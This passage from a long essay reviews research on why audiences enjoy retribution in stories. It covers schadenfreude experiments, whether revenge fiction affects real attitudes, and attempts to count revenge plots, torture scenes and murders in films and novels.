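In a companion study, *Validating a Set of Retribution Narratives for Use in Media Psychology Research*, Grizzard, Fitzgerald and Francemone (2020) checked that the stories worked as intended. Readers saw the punishment as steadily more severe from the first ending to the third, so these stories avoided the problem in Lewis's fairy tale. Preference followed an inverted U, peaking at the fitting punishment. Expected enjoyment rose in a roughly straight line, so the step from fitting to excessive punishment added about as much as the step from forgiveness to fitting punishment. Appreciation fell along a curve as the punishment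 became more severe.

A quick "like" may combine fun with approval, which would explain why people can like an ending less than another while expecting to enjoy it more. Suppose a reader scores forgiveness 1 for fun, the fitting punishment 2 and the excessive punishment 3, then takes two points off the first and last because they seem unfair. The totals are −1, 2 and 1, so the reader likes the fitting punishment most even though the excessive one is more fun. These numbers are invented, but the researchers did find that liking seemed to go with enjoyment when the wrongdoer suffered and with appreciation when he was forgiven.

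But the endings differ in more than severity. The whiskey is worth exactly what the thief took, so the victim ends up roughly compensated, and a reader who likes that ending may care more about the victim's loss than about the thief's suffering. The pornography gains the victim nothing and is the nearest thing in the story to vindictive retaliation. But it is also a prank, and a reader may expect to enjoy it because it is funny. Replacing it with something equally severe but less funny, such as the loss of another $200, would help show whether readers enjoy the extra suffering or the joke.

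The forgiving ending is a special case too. Readers can admire the generosity of a victim who buys the thief a coffee. A thief who keeps the money because nobody finds out also escapes punishment, but that ending gives readers nothing to admire. We can therefore infer little from audiences' high appreciation of forgiveness about how they feel when a villain gets away with it.

The students' ratings were also predictions of how enjoyable an episode would be, based on a plot they could read in a minute rather than an episode they had watched. Over an hour of television, viewers might come to hate the thief and want a harsher ending, or get to know him and want a milder one. College students are also a narrow group to generalize from to audiences as a whole.

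A villain's gruesome death may also please an audience but stay with them less than a death that made them sad. Neuroscience News' *In Fiction, We Remember the Deaths That Make Us Sad* reports a later study in which Grizzard and colleagues asked 506 people online to think of a death scene. One group had to choose a meaningful death, another a pleasurable one, and the third any death. Grizzard concluded that people generally find the fictional deaths they recall meaningful and a cause for reflection.

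### A quick sense of fairness

Lewis's experiment tested the narrative enjoyment and appreciation rationale, a theory that audiences judge stories with fast moral intuitions, including care (a dislike of others' pain) and fairness (which includes the wish to see cheats punished). According to the theory, if an ending satisfies one intuition without offending another, people judge it quickly and enjoy it. If the intuitions conflict, people have to deliberate, which takes longer and may leave them appreciating the story more than enjoying it.

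On this account, the whiskey ending is easy to judge because it satisfies fairness and does the thief little harm. The coffee ending satisfies care but leaves the thief unpunished. The excessive revenge satisfies the wish for punishment but violates care, so readers should hesitate over it and like it less, as the students did. The older children in Lewis's study also took longer over the harsh ending, about 2.5 seconds compared with 1.8 for the fitting one. The theory predicted that they would be slow with the forgiving ending, but they were quickest with it, at 1.6 seconds.

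The theory has more trouble explaining why the students expected excessive revenge to be the most enjoyable ending. According to Lewis, earlier research found that endings with conflicting moral intuitions reduced enjoyment but not appreciation. That fits the students' responses to forgiveness but not to excessive revenge. Perhaps they cared too little about the thief for his suffering to bother them, but then they had no conflict to resolve and no reason to hesitate.

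Grizzard suggests that students paused for different reasons: over forgiveness to reflect, and over excessive punishment to savour it. The appreciation and enjoyment ratings are consistent with this, but we can't tell from a response time whether a reader is relishing the revenge or uneasy about it. Asking students what they were thinking about, or recording their expressions, might help. Lewis did film the children's faces, but detected no change in expression when the ending arrived.

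In the student experiment, a fast response to a fitting punishment could come from an innate sense of fairness or from years of stories in which the punishment fits. The experiment therefore can't show, as The Lantern reported it did, that people have a gut instinct for retribution and have to learn forgiveness. People also respond quickly to what they have practised, and a college student has seen many villains get what they deserve. Arthur Raney's argument that audiences learn templates for heroes and villains would apply just as well to endings.

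People also disagree about what is fair. Raney and Bryant proposed that each viewer arrives with an idea of the right punishment and compares it with the one on the screen. The closer the two are, the more the viewer enjoys the justice of the story:

satisfaction with justice = −|punishment shown − punishment the viewer thinks right|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, so a punishment two steps too harsh is as unsatisfying as one two steps too mild. If one viewer thinks a theft deserves a punishment of 3 and another thinks it deserves 6, a punishment of 6 is three points too harsh for the first viewer and right for the second. Punishment labeled "excessive" in an experiment may therefore seem fitting to part of the audience. The companion study gives some support for this, as it identified vigilantism, empathy and sex as the traits most worth measuring to explain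 why readers respond differently.

### An evolved interest in watching cheats punished

*Comeuppance*, by the literary critic William Flesch (2009), uses evolutionary biology to explain why readers care what happens to invented people. *The Biology of Literary Affect* (Wall, 2010) compares this to Hamlet's question about why an actor should weep for Hecuba, a queen who is nothing to him. Flesch begins with gossip and, according to *Vicarious Experience, or How to Think Biologically about Literature* (Benzon, 2015), spends half the book on research into cooperation, signalling and altruistic punishment. Altruistic punishment means punishing someone for wronging other people, even though doing so leaves the punisher worse off.

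The argument is roughly that cooperation collapses if cheats prosper, so a group does better when some members will go to the trouble of punishing them. Those members need to know who cheated, and everyone else benefits from knowing who can be relied on to punish cheats. On this account, people evolved a strong interest in the conduct of others, even in dealings that do not affect them, and a wish to see cheats punished. Gossip about real people and fiction about imaginary ones both satisfy this interest.

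A taste for punishment that evolved to discourage cheating could easily overshoot. Cheating stops being worthwhile only when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

A thief who takes $50 at a time and is caught once in every four thefts will still profit unless the penalty exceeds $200. A reader who considers only one theft would call that penalty excessive. People might therefore enjoy seeing a thief lose far more than he took, which would explain why the students expected excessive revenge to be fun. But severe punishment also provokes feuds, and a man who punishes too harshly is a dangerous neighbour, so evolution could just as well have favoured restraint. Flesch's theory explains why people would watch cheats closely, but not how much suffering an audience should want. The fairness account makes a more definite prediction, that liking will fall once a punishment goes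 too far, as it did among the students.

In *Preschool children and chimpanzees incur costs to watch punishment of antisocial others*, Mendes, Steinbeis and colleagues directly tested interest in watching punishment. Children aged four to six met two characters in a puppet theatre. One offered them a favourite toy and handed it over, while the other offered a toy and then took it back. A third character hit each of the two characters in turn, and the curtain soon came down. The children could then spend tokens, otherwise exchangeable for stickers, to raise the curtain and see more.

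Six-year-olds spent more tokens to watch the mean character being hit than to watch the kind one being hit. Four- and five-year-olds showed no clear preference. The six-year-olds also mixed smiles with frowns more often when the mean character was suffering, which the researchers link to schadenfreude, or pleasure at another's misfortune. All the children had already seen some of the beating before the curtain fell, so those who spent tokens wanted to see more. But they could only choose more of the same punishment, not a harsher one, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether children want excessive punishment.

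The researchers ran a similar test on 16 chimpanzees, with a kind person who gave them food and a mean one who offered it and then withdrew it. The chimpanzees had to push open a heavy sliding door to keep watching a person being punished. Half of them did so for the mean person, and three did for the kind one. In a further test, 14 chimpanzees watched the two people treat another chimpanzee in these ways. They begged more from the kind person afterwards, so they had noticed the difference, but they were no more willing to open the door to see the mean person punished than the kind one.

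Readers of fiction are in the same position as those 14 chimpanzees, since the villain has never done anything to them. The result suggests that wanting to see one's own enemies punished is not enough to explain the appeal of retributive plots. People would also need to care about wrongs done to strangers, which the experiment did not test in children. Humans may differ from chimpanzees here. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that researchers have been unable to get laboratory chimpanzees to punish a thief who stole from somebody else. By contrast, in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) showed eight-month-old babies a screen on which looking at a character made a stone fall and crush it. From five experiments with 120 infants, they concluded that the babies used their gaze to punish characters who had behaved badly.

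If the interpretation of the babies' gaze is right, people take an interest in punishing strangers' wrongs before they can follow a plot, which supports Flesch. But it would not show whether they want the wrongdoer to suffer for its own sake. Nikolaus Steinbeis, one of the researchers on the puppet experiment, says in Neuroscience News' *Vengeance is Sweet* that the team cannot definitely say the children and chimpanzees felt spite, only that they were eager to watch.

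## Do people who enjoy punishment in stories approve of it in life?

Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer (2024) note in *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* that most people call revenge morally wrong but enjoy stories in which a victim gets even. These attitudes are compatible because people can enjoy an outcome without approving of the person who brought it about, although in experiments enjoyment and approval tend to rise together. The experiments that come closest to testing whether retributive plots make people more willing to approve of real retaliation have found little evidence that they do.

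### Pleasure when a cheat loses

One view of schadenfreude is that people enjoy someone's misfortune when they think that person deserved it. In *Aligning with the Agent of Justice*, Yam, Huang and colleagues quote a writer who thought the joy comes from "the evidence of justice triumphing before our eyes" and not from the suffering.

They tested this with trust games. One player, the investor, sends some of his points to another, the trustee. The points quadruple on the way, and the trustee decides how many to send back. In the first experiment, 81 Oxford students started with 100 points each and needed 110 to win a chocolate bar. If a student sent 40 points and got 50 back, both players would finish with exactly 110. But the trustee, which was really a computer program, sent back nothing.

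The student then watched the cheat play the investor with somebody else. The cheat sent 50 points and asked for 75 in return. He got them in one version and got nothing in the other. In the last two of three further experiments, an onlooker punished the cheat directly by taking away about half his points. After each punishment, participants rated their pleasure at it from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Cheat punished | Cheat not punished | Difference in standard deviations |
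|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 4.46 | 3.08 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 165 | 3.92 | 3.29 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 159 | 3.93 | 2.10 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 376 | 4.36 | 1.99 | 1.88 |

(For the second experiment the paper prints a difference of 1.38, which does not fit its own averages.)

Participants were randomly assigned to see the cheat punished or not, so his punishment did cause the extra pleasure. But the others saw him prosper or lose almost nothing, so they had little or no misfortune to enjoy. Even those who saw him punished rated their pleasure near the middle of the scale on average, which suggests mild satisfaction more than glee.

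The evidence about desert is weaker, because in the first experiment the researchers measured whether students thought the cheat deserved his loss but did not vary whether he deserved it. Students who thought the loss was deserved enjoyed it more (r = .51). When the researchers held those judgements constant, the effect of punishment on pleasure shrank from 1.36 points to 0.89, so about a third of the effect was associated with them. But a student who enjoyed the loss for some other reason might have decided afterwards that it was deserved. In the second experiment an innocent player lost points in the same way, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they had enjoyed that.

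The third experiment is the most relevant to fiction, where the villain has usually wronged somebody else. Half the participants lost points to the cheat themselves, and half watched him cheat another player. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed his punishment. With 159 people the experiment could have missed a small difference, but people do not seem to need a personal grudge to enjoy seeing a cheat punished.

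In *Schadenfreude After Vicarious Revenge*, Dyduch-Hazar, Mitschke and Eder compared reactions to a guilty and an innocent person's pain. Petrova (2026) describes the procedure in *The psychology of schadenfreude*. Students believed they were playing a reaction-time game over a live video link, and the loser of each round heard a burst of static through headphones. Some opponents gave the student painfully loud bursts, while others gave quiet ones. When the student won, a computer chose a harsh burst for the opponent, who either grimaced or kept a blank face as the student watched. The opponents were actors in recordings, and the researchers rigged the game so that everyone lost half the rounds. Sensors on the skin, which can detect smiles and frowns too slight for an onlooker to notice, recorded activity in the student's cheek, eye and brow muscles.

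The students smiled when a provoking opponent grimaced and frowned when a mild one did. Because the researchers controlled how the opponents behaved, we can conclude that provocation changes how people respond to an opponent's pain. But the students may not have been reacting only to whether the opponent deserved the pain, since someone who blasts you with noise also makes you angry, and the mild opponents also acted friendlier. In Science in Poland's *Study explains why people secretly enjoy the misfortune of others*, Dyduch-Hazar herself attributes the reaction to anger at a particular rival.

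The students did not smile when a provoking opponent kept a blank face during the blast of noise. If they had wanted only to see him punished for the provocation, the blast should have been enough, so they seem to have wanted suffering more than justice. But the blank face may also have suggested that the noise was harmless, and so not much of a punishment. It would be useful to compare an opponent who calmly forfeited a prize, because he would clearly have lost something without being in pain. It would also help to vary the sexes of both groups, since most of the students were women and all the opponents were men.

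### Approval of the person who punishes

In the first trust-game experiment, students enjoyed the cheat's loss but thought less of the player who caused it than of one who paid the cheat what he asked. The average ratings were 3.77 and 5.26 out of 7, respectively (d = 1.31, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations). The punisher had betrayed an investor's trust, which probably explains his low rating. In the second experiment, participants judged a player less harshly for cheating the cheat than for cheating an innocent person (3.06 against 2.25), but they still disapproved.

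Participants approved of punishers who had permission. In the fourth experiment, they rated an onlooker who took about half the cheat's points 5.21 on average, compared with 2.89 for one who took almost nothing. Approval in these games seems to depend on how someone punishes as well as whom they punish, so it may not extend to the many fictional avengers who break the law.

Yam and colleagues wanted to know whether pleasure helps to produce the approval. They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through measured steps and a part that does not:

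total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

2.32 = 0.73 + 1.59

Punishment raised the onlooker's rating by 2.32 points. Some combination of belief in a just world, judgements of desert, and schadenfreude accounted for 1.59 of those points. The researchers had predicted that punishment would restore people's belief that the world is just, which would make the cheat's loss seem deserved, which would please them and so make them like the punisher. That chain was statistically significant but contributed only 0.02 points. The calculation rests on correlations among answers that people gave at about the same time, so participants may instead have enjoyed the punishment because they liked the punisher.

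In *When do two wrongs make a right?*, Travaglino, Mirisola and colleagues addressed this problem by trying to change how much pleasure people felt. In five experiments with 1,676 people in Britain and Italy, they described cyberattacks and violent intimidation by criminal groups against national institutions. People who had read that the institution was corrupt supported the illegal attack more, and their schadenfreude statistically accounted for part of the increase. Anger and disgust did not account for the link between schadenfreude and support.

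*When crime feels like justice* (2026), an article from Travaglino's university, Royal Holloway, describes the fourth experiment, in which participants read about either British or Russian hackers attacking a corrupt British institution. Participants felt less schadenfreude when the hackers were Russian, and support dropped sharply, although the crime was the same. What the institution deserved can't explain this difference, because it was equally corrupt in both versions.

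The fifth experiment compared a neutral description of the attacks with a more satisfying one, in which they were witty, clever and motivated by justice. People who read the satisfying version thought the attacks were more legitimate, even after the researchers controlled for how much readers thought the institution deserved them. The stolen-fifty-dollars story suggested that readers may enjoy harsh revenge because it is funny, and this result suggests that wit may also make revenge seem more acceptable.

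These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, but neither changed only how much participants enjoyed the attack. British participants may see a Russian attack as a threat to their country. Telling people that the attackers wanted justice also gives them a reason to approve of the attack whether or not they enjoy it. In another experiment, participants' support barely changed when they learned that the criminals also did other harm, such as trafficking drugs or stealing personal data.

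People are less forgiving of revenge in a private quarrel. Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer had 986 Polish students read about someone whose romantic partner had betrayed them. The victim either took revenge or did not, and felt either good or bad afterwards. On a seven-point scale of moral condemnation, students gave avengers an average of 3.66 and victims who did not take revenge 2.20. Taking revenge explained about 23% of the variation in condemnation. Feeling good about it made avengers look slightly worse, which explained about 1.5% of the variation.

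An average of 3.66 is just below the middle of the scale, so the students disapproved of revenge more than of restraint but didn't strongly condemn it. Much like the readers in the enjoyment experiments, they were judging an invented character in a short story. The gap between enjoying revenge and condemning it may therefore come partly from the questions they were asked, since people can say whether they like an ending without deciding whether the character did the right thing.

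### Whether stories change what people approve of

To find out whether a story changes how far people approve of punishment, researchers have to vary what people watch or read and then ask them about something outside the story. Lachlan did this with professional wrestling in a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Media Exposure's Impact on Latitude of Moral Sanction for Violent Reprisal* (2003). Earlier experiments had suggested that people become more aggressive after watching justified violence. But the violence in those experiments always came from a likeable hero, so it was unclear whether the justification or the hero caused the effect.

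Lachlan gave 225 students a page of background on the wrestler Rob Van Dam. It described him as an honest family man, a widely despised cheat, or neither. It also gave a good reason for his attack on a rival (his employer had forced him to do it, to save people's jobs), a bad reason (money and status), or no known reason. The students then all watched the same four-minute clip, in which he attacks the rival from behind and hits him in the face with a title belt.

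Next they read about Joe, a likeable student who runs into Tony, a campus bully. Tony has threatened to knock Joe unconscious and usually carries out such threats. Joe had 15 possible responses, ranging from extremely kind (1) through neutral (8) to extremely violent (15), and the students picked the most acceptable one.

The average choice was 6.74, on the peaceful side of neutral. Lachlan's planned tests found no sign that the wrestler's character or motive affected people's choices. In an analysis he added later, the combination of character and motive explained about 5% of the variation (η² = .05), but the effect was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for personality and background. The pattern was also hard to interpret, because the most peaceful group (average 5.28) and the least peaceful (7.79) had both read about the neutral wrestler.

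Lachlan was more worried by the range of responses that at least half of each group found acceptable. This range included mild aggression in only one group, the students who had watched a likeable wrestler attack for a bad reason. He thought that regularly watching such scenes might permanently raise the level of violence people accept. The evidence for this is weak, because each group had about 25 students and one or two of them could push a response past the halfway mark.

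The experiment was also a poor test of retributive plots. Every student saw the clip, so Lachlan could compare different presentations of violence but could not compare watching violence with watching none. The attack was unprovoked, and the students barely enjoyed it, with group averages between about 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Joe is trying to protect himself from Tony, so a student who thinks it is acceptable for Joe to hit first does not necessarily approve of vindictive retaliation.

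In another experiment, 140 American undergraduates read a story about two candidates for Congress. The hero's opponent, Peter, is grieving for a daughter who died in a drunk-driving accident, and has funded his campaign through insider trading. The students answered questions about crime at least a week before reading the story and again afterward.

Students who identified more with Peter came to identify more with criminals in general (β = .24). They also became more supportive of longer sentences for economic crime (β = −.27 for leniency), although the researchers had expected them to become more lenient. Identification was not significantly related to the prison terms they chose for three sample cases (β = −.07). The researchers suggest that readers may have felt guilt or shame on Peter's behalf and concluded that he deserved punishment.

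The researchers describe the changes in attitude as effects of identifying with Peter, but the design can't establish that. They tried to control identification by revealing his crime either early or late in the story, but the timing made no overall difference. The late revelation increased identification only among the 42 men, in an unplanned analysis. The students who identified with Peter may have been people who would think harder about both criminals and sentences after reading any story about fraud. There was also no group that read an unrelated story. If the finding is right, a story can make readers feel closer to criminals and more punitive towards them at the same time, so we can't infer their views on punishment from their sympathies.

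Both experiments measured attitudes immediately after a single short clip or story, so they provide little evidence about people who have watched villains being punished every week since childhood. To test the effects of repeated viewing, researchers would need to assign people to watch months of retributive or non-retributive drama, then ask them about wrongs unlike those in the plots.

### How revenge feels afterwards

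A reader who cheers for an avenger may wrongly expect revenge to make him feel better. In a 2008 study by Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues, people played a game with a free rider, someone who benefits from other people's contributions without making his own. Some players could punish him and others could not, while another group predicted how they would feel if they could. The Association for Psychological Science reports that punishers felt worse than this group had predicted, and worse than people who had not punished anyone. Ten minutes later, they were still brooding about the free rider more than the others were.

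Yam and colleagues also cite a finding from the same research that people felt better when they watched someone else punish the offender than when they took revenge themselves. An audience only watches, so it may get more pleasure from a revenge plot than the avenger would get from the revenge.

Fade Eadeh and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had missed the pleasant side of revenge because they measured mood, which is diffuse and lasting, instead of emotion, which is brief and has a clear cause. *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes their three experiments, each with about 200 people. In the first, some participants read a news account of American forces killing Osama bin Laden, and others read about the Olympic Games. Both groups then rated how well 25 adjectives, such as "satisfied", "irritated" and "sad",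 described their feelings.

Reading about the killing of Osama bin Laden put people in a worse mood, as in earlier research, but it also gave them positive feelings. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the comparison passage about the Olympics with one about food allergies and stopped describing the killing as retaliation for the September 11 attacks. Eadeh thinks this is because people like seeing a bad man punished but dislike being reminded of what he did.

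The participants had only read about revenge, not taken it, so the results may apply more to audiences than to avengers. The passages also differed in much more than revenge, since an article about bin Laden brings terrorism and death to mind and an article about food allergies does not. A third group that read about the September 11 attacks but not about bin Laden's killing would have helped to show which feelings came from the revenge. Andreas Eder, who also worked on the smiling study, has studied people who did retaliate, and *Revenge is sweet* (Warren, 2021) reports a similar mixture of pleasure and later bitterness.

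People don't always expect revenge to feel good. The Polish students in Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer's experiment also guessed how the betrayed lover would feel the next day. They expected avengers to feel guiltier than victims who had not retaliated (3.47 against 2.32 out of 7) and less happy (2.86 against 3.63). Carlsmith's forecasters were more optimistic, perhaps because they were thinking about their own revenge on someone who had just annoyed them.

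People may punish even when they expect to feel bad afterwards. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes research by Gollwitzer and Brad Bushman in which people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood, and argues that they were trying to restore justice. But most people who want revenge never take it. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, cites a survey of students in which 64% had wanted revenge, 19% had acted on the wish and 1.6% had used physical violence. So even if stories made people want revenge more, they might not lead many more people to take it.

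People's feelings about revenge also depend on whether they stop to think. Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer describe a 2016 experiment in which Gollwitzer and colleagues told people about a victim who wanted revenge. People felt more positive emotions when a second task kept their minds occupied than when they weighed the pros and cons. We can't tell from this comparison whether distraction increased the pleasure or deliberation reduced it, and the experiment concerned emotions rather than moral judgements. But it may help explain how someone can enjoy a revenge film and condemn revenge in a survey, since viewers following a plot have little time to reflect, while survey respondents have to stop and decide whether revenge is right.

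## How common are revenge plots?

Nobody appears to have published a count of revenge plots across a defined body of films, novels or folktales. Researchers have counted related things, including punished villains, excessive reprisals, torture scenes and murders. Their figures show that popular fiction is violent and that most films reward good characters and punish bad ones, but not how often a character sets out to repay a wrong or how often the story presents this as right.

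### Main plot, motive or scene

Any count of revenge plots would depend on how much of a story revenge has to take up. In *The Count of Monte Cristo* it is the main plot. In *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan* it is the villain's motive, while the hero is trying to keep his crew alive. Revenge can also be one scene in a story about something else.

*Moments for Perceptive Narration Analysis* (2023) defines a "comeuppance" as a moment when a character who has behaved badly suffers something he could be said to deserve. In *Toy Story*, the jealous cowboy doll Woody kicks a checkers piece, which bounces off a wall and hits him in the face. In *Up*, a court sends an old man to a retirement home for hitting a builder with his cane. Both scenes contain retribution, but neither film is a revenge story. Such moments also make audiences less annoyed with the character, so the scene in *Toy Story* may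 be meant to keep Woody likeable.

User tags on film websites give a rough measure of how common revenge plots are. *MPST* (Kar, Maharjan and colleagues, 2018) matched plot summaries of 14,828 films with tags from two such sites and merged tags with similar meanings, leaving 71. "Revenge" is one of the 71 but not among the four most common, which are "murder" (5,732 films), "violence" (4,426), "flashback" (2,937) and "romantic" (2,906). At most 2,906 films can therefore have the "revenge" tag, or just under 20%.

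That is an upper limit on the tag's use, but the true share of revenge plots could be higher. Half the films have only one or two tags, and a user who has already tagged a film "murder" and "violence" may not bother to add "revenge". Users also apply the tag to different kinds of story. For *Multi-view Story Characterization from Movie Plot Synopses and Reviews* (2019), annotators judged whether a program's proposed tags suited each film. Three accepted "revenge" for *A Time to Kill*, in which a father shoots the men who raped his daughter. Two accepted it for *Valmont*, a costume drama about seduction in which a marquise schemes against an unfaithful lover.

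Broader surveys of film themes can count revenge films under other themes. The film researcher Stephen Follows sorted the plots of 25,353 films by their moral messages in *What is replacing love as the dominant theme of movies?* Romance was central to more than half of early films but is now central to fewer than a fifth, while empowerment and resilience appear in over 60% of modern ones. His *What are the most common moral lessons within movies?* found that the most common lesson in 5,931 recent films was courage in the face of fear or injustice, at 40.6%. Neither article gives a figure for revenge. A film about a widow who hunts down her husband's killers could count as empowerment in the first and courage in the second.

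### Punished villains in popular films

The pilot study by Grizzard and colleagues, whose box-office results are described above, also measured how often its 86 films rewarded good characters and punished bad ones. In each film's Wikipedia summary, coders picked the three characters whose names appeared most often, then rated their morality and their fates from −2 to +2. The most prominent character counted three times as much as the third:

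film's score = sum of (importance × morality × outcome)

Suppose a very good hero triumphs (3 × 2 × 2 = 12), a fairly good friend does fairly well (2 × 1 × 1 = 2) and a very bad villain dies (1 × −2 × −2 = 4). The film scores 18 out of a possible 24.

About 73% of the films had a positive score, 12.8% had a negative one, and the rest scored zero. The paper reports a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is far too small for 86 films. A standard calculation gives about nine points, so the true share of positive scores could be roughly 64% to 83%.

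Even the low end of that range is a clear majority, but a film can score above zero without anyone suffering. Three kind friends who all end up very happy would give their film the maximum score of 24. If the villain in the example above escaped with a fortune, his contribution would change from +4 to −4, and the film would still score 10. Coders also counted loneliness, injury and failure as punishments, and did not record whether another character had inflicted them in return for a wrong. The 73% therefore measures how common just endings are, and many or very few of those endings could result from revenge.

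Writers may also punish villains because they are required to. Follows notes that the Hays Code, which American studios adopted in the 1930s, required films to reward virtue and punish crime. It also prohibited films with modern settings from justifying revenge. A large collection of old Hollywood films could therefore contain many punished criminals but few avengers portrayed as justified.

### Reprisals on television

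The National Television Violence Study, a large American project of the 1990s, recorded the motives for violent acts on television, including retaliation. According to *The Spiral of Violence* (Lachlan, Tamborini and colleagues, 2009), the study found that much of the violence was justified, meaning that characters were defending themselves, retaliating for earlier acts or acting for a related reason, but that disliked characters committed most violent acts. Knowing that the motive was retaliation isn't enough to judge whether a reprisal was proportionate, since burning down a house over a stolen bicycle is also retaliation.

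Lachlan and colleagues studied whether retaliation in professional wrestling, a scripted serial with heroes and villains, was proportionate to the provocation. They coded 36 hours of *Raw* and *SmackDown* from the autumn of 2002, recording a new interaction whenever the attacker, the target or the type of act changed. Insults and threats counted as well as blows. Coders compared each act with the one that had prompted it. If a wrestler was punched twice, two punches back were equal retribution, one was under-retribution, and three were over-retribution. Coders identified heroes by the crowd's cheers and villains by its boos.

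Of 1,136 wrestling interactions, 95.0% exceeded the provocation, 3.3% fell short of it and 1.7% matched it. Heroes exceeded the provocation in 91% of their interactions and villains in 96%. Even when wrestlers had a motive that the researchers classed as socially acceptable, such as retaliation, protecting a life or winning the match, 88% of their acts were excessive.

These percentages are less alarming than they look, because one extra punch was enough to make a reprisal excessive. The coding also covered every interaction, although some must have been opening attacks rather than reprisals. The crowd neither cheered nor booed the attacker in 831 of the interactions, and only 137 were by recognisable heroes. Still, wrestling is a clear case of popular drama in which likeable characters rarely limit themselves to equal retaliation, though an extreme one, since a wrestling show depends on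 the fight continuing.

The coders had separate categories for retaliation and for "amusement", which meant violence purely to enjoy the victim's suffering. Lachlan and colleagues didn't report a figure for each, because they merged retaliation into a broader group of acceptable motives and amusement into a group of unacceptable ones. Someone who retaliates because he wants his enemy to suffer fits both categories.

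### Torture in popular films

Torture scenes come closer to vindictive retaliation, because the torturer intends to cause pain. *Wait, There's Torture in Zootopia?* (Delehanty and Kearns, 2020) covered the 20 highest-grossing films in North America for each year from 2008 to 2017. It counted a scene as torture if someone deliberately inflicted severe physical or mental suffering on a particular victim who could neither fight back nor leave. The 200 films contained 284 such scenes. At least one appeared in 59.5% of the films, including three of the seven rated G (suitable for all ages).

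| Purpose of the torture | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| To get information or force the victim to act | 55.5% |
| To punish | 33.5% |
| Both | 11.1% |

Villains did the torturing in 61.3% of scenes and heroes in 34.9%. The odds that the torturer wanted information or cooperation, rather than only to punish, were about twice as high for heroes as for villains. In *Zootopia*, for example, a rabbit police officer gets help from a crime boss, whose polar bears dangle a crook over icy water until he talks. Torture for information or cooperation worked in 72.7% of the scenes where somebody tried it, and slightly more often for heroes than for villains.

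Heroes in these films mostly hurt people because it is useful, and villains are more likely than heroes to hurt people for its own sake. A viewer might learn the worrying lesson that cruelty gets results, but that is different from learning that revenge is satisfying. The figures may not measure revenge accurately, however. Delehanty and Kearns defined punitive torture by the aim of hurting the victim, so the category may include sadists with no grievance. They also excluded pain that was incidental to a killing, so their figures would leave out an avenger who just shoots his brother's murderer.

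### Murder in novels

Morin, Acerbi and Sobchuk (2019), in *Why people die in novels*, coded the causes of death in Wikipedia summaries of 744 twentieth-century American novels, at most one per author. In the 489 novels where somebody died, homicide accounted for 44% of deaths on average, compared with about 8% among real Americans aged 15 to 49 in 1990. The share was 27% in general fiction, which excluded crime novels, thrillers, war novels, science fiction and fantasy. Among 180 novels whose plots seemed to last a year or less, other characters murdered about 11% of the cast. Executions made up about 1% of deaths, a far higher share than in real life.

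The researchers did not code motives, and a murder can be either the wrong that starts a revenge plot, as when Claudius kills Hamlet's father, or the revenge that ends it. Many fictional murders are neither, because the killer wants an inheritance or needs to silence a witness, and a detective catches him. Such stories are retributive but not about revenge. Summaries may also inflate the figure, since a contributor with only 300 words will mention a murder before a death from illness.

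A second study by Morin and colleagues compared 811 novels by women with 10,810 letters and diary entries by American women, most of whom were not writing for publication. Words connected with killing, such as "war" and "execution", were no more common in the novels. Murder may be common in the plots of novels even if little of the text is about killing. Counting words and counting plots could therefore give very different impressions of how violent fiction is, and the same would be true of revenge.

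Gardiner, in *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased*, describes an analysis of dialogue from more than 166,000 English-language films over five decades. It found that characters talk about committing murder more often than they used to, even in films that are not about crime. This doesn't show that revenge plots have become more common, because a character who says "I'll kill him" may be motivated by something else, such as jealousy, or may not mean it literally.

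### Looking for revenge with software

A full count of revenge plots across thousands of novels would probably need a program. In *Themes of Revenge*, Neuman, Erez and colleagues (2022) built one to detect vengeful writing, mainly in the hope of identifying people who might commit attacks. They described revenge as a sequence in which someone feels humiliated, unjustly treated and alone, then imagines the pleasure of humiliating the offender in return. For each element, they compiled a list of associated words from 22 million web pages. The program takes the 100 most distinctive words in a document, measures how close they are in meaning to the words on each list, and uses the results to classify the document as vengeful or not.

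They tested it on 83 vengeful texts, mostly from online forums about revenge, and 83 ordinary blogs. The best version found all the vengeful texts in its test set, and 94% of the texts it flagged were vengeful. It still did well after the researchers deleted the word "revenge". The task became much harder when they mixed the same 83 texts with 4,829 blogs, which is more like searching a library. One of the two best versions found 67% of the vengeful texts, and only 49% of the texts it flagged were vengeful.

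These two rates can be used to correct a count:

estimated number = number flagged × share of flags that are right ÷ share of cases found

At those rates the program would flag about 115 texts. The formula gives a true total of 115 × 0.49 ÷ 0.67, or about 84, so reporting the number of flags would overstate the total by more than a third. The correction works only if the rates come from the same kind of text. If revenge were more common in novels than in blogs, a larger share of the flags would be right in novels.

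The program would probably work poorly on novels in any case. It was trained on people's descriptions of their own grievances, and it reduces a document of any length to 100 words. For a novel as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, many of those words might concern ships, banks and the opera rather than revenge. Neuman and colleagues tried it on the lines of two film characters, the freed slave in *Django Unchained* and the title character of *Joker*. Django's lines were closer to the vocabulary of revenge on eight of nine measures. They offered this only as an illustration, and had chosen Django because they already thought he was the more vengeful.

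Language models can label both vocabulary and events. Hallenberg (2025), in *Investigating Literary Motifs in Ancient and Medieval Novels with Large Language Models*, trained one on 74 hand-labelled examples and used it to list the motifs in each short passage of Greek love novels from the first to the fifteenth centuries. Other software grouped the results into 350 motifs. The most frequent were the change from day to night, a maiden's beauty and the cruelty of fate, and revenge was not among the top 34. This may partly reflect the genre, but revenge is also hard to detect in short passages. A program reading Dumas a page at a time would find imprisonment, disguise, letters and dinner parties, but it would have to connect them across hundreds of pages to identify them as parts of a revenge plan.

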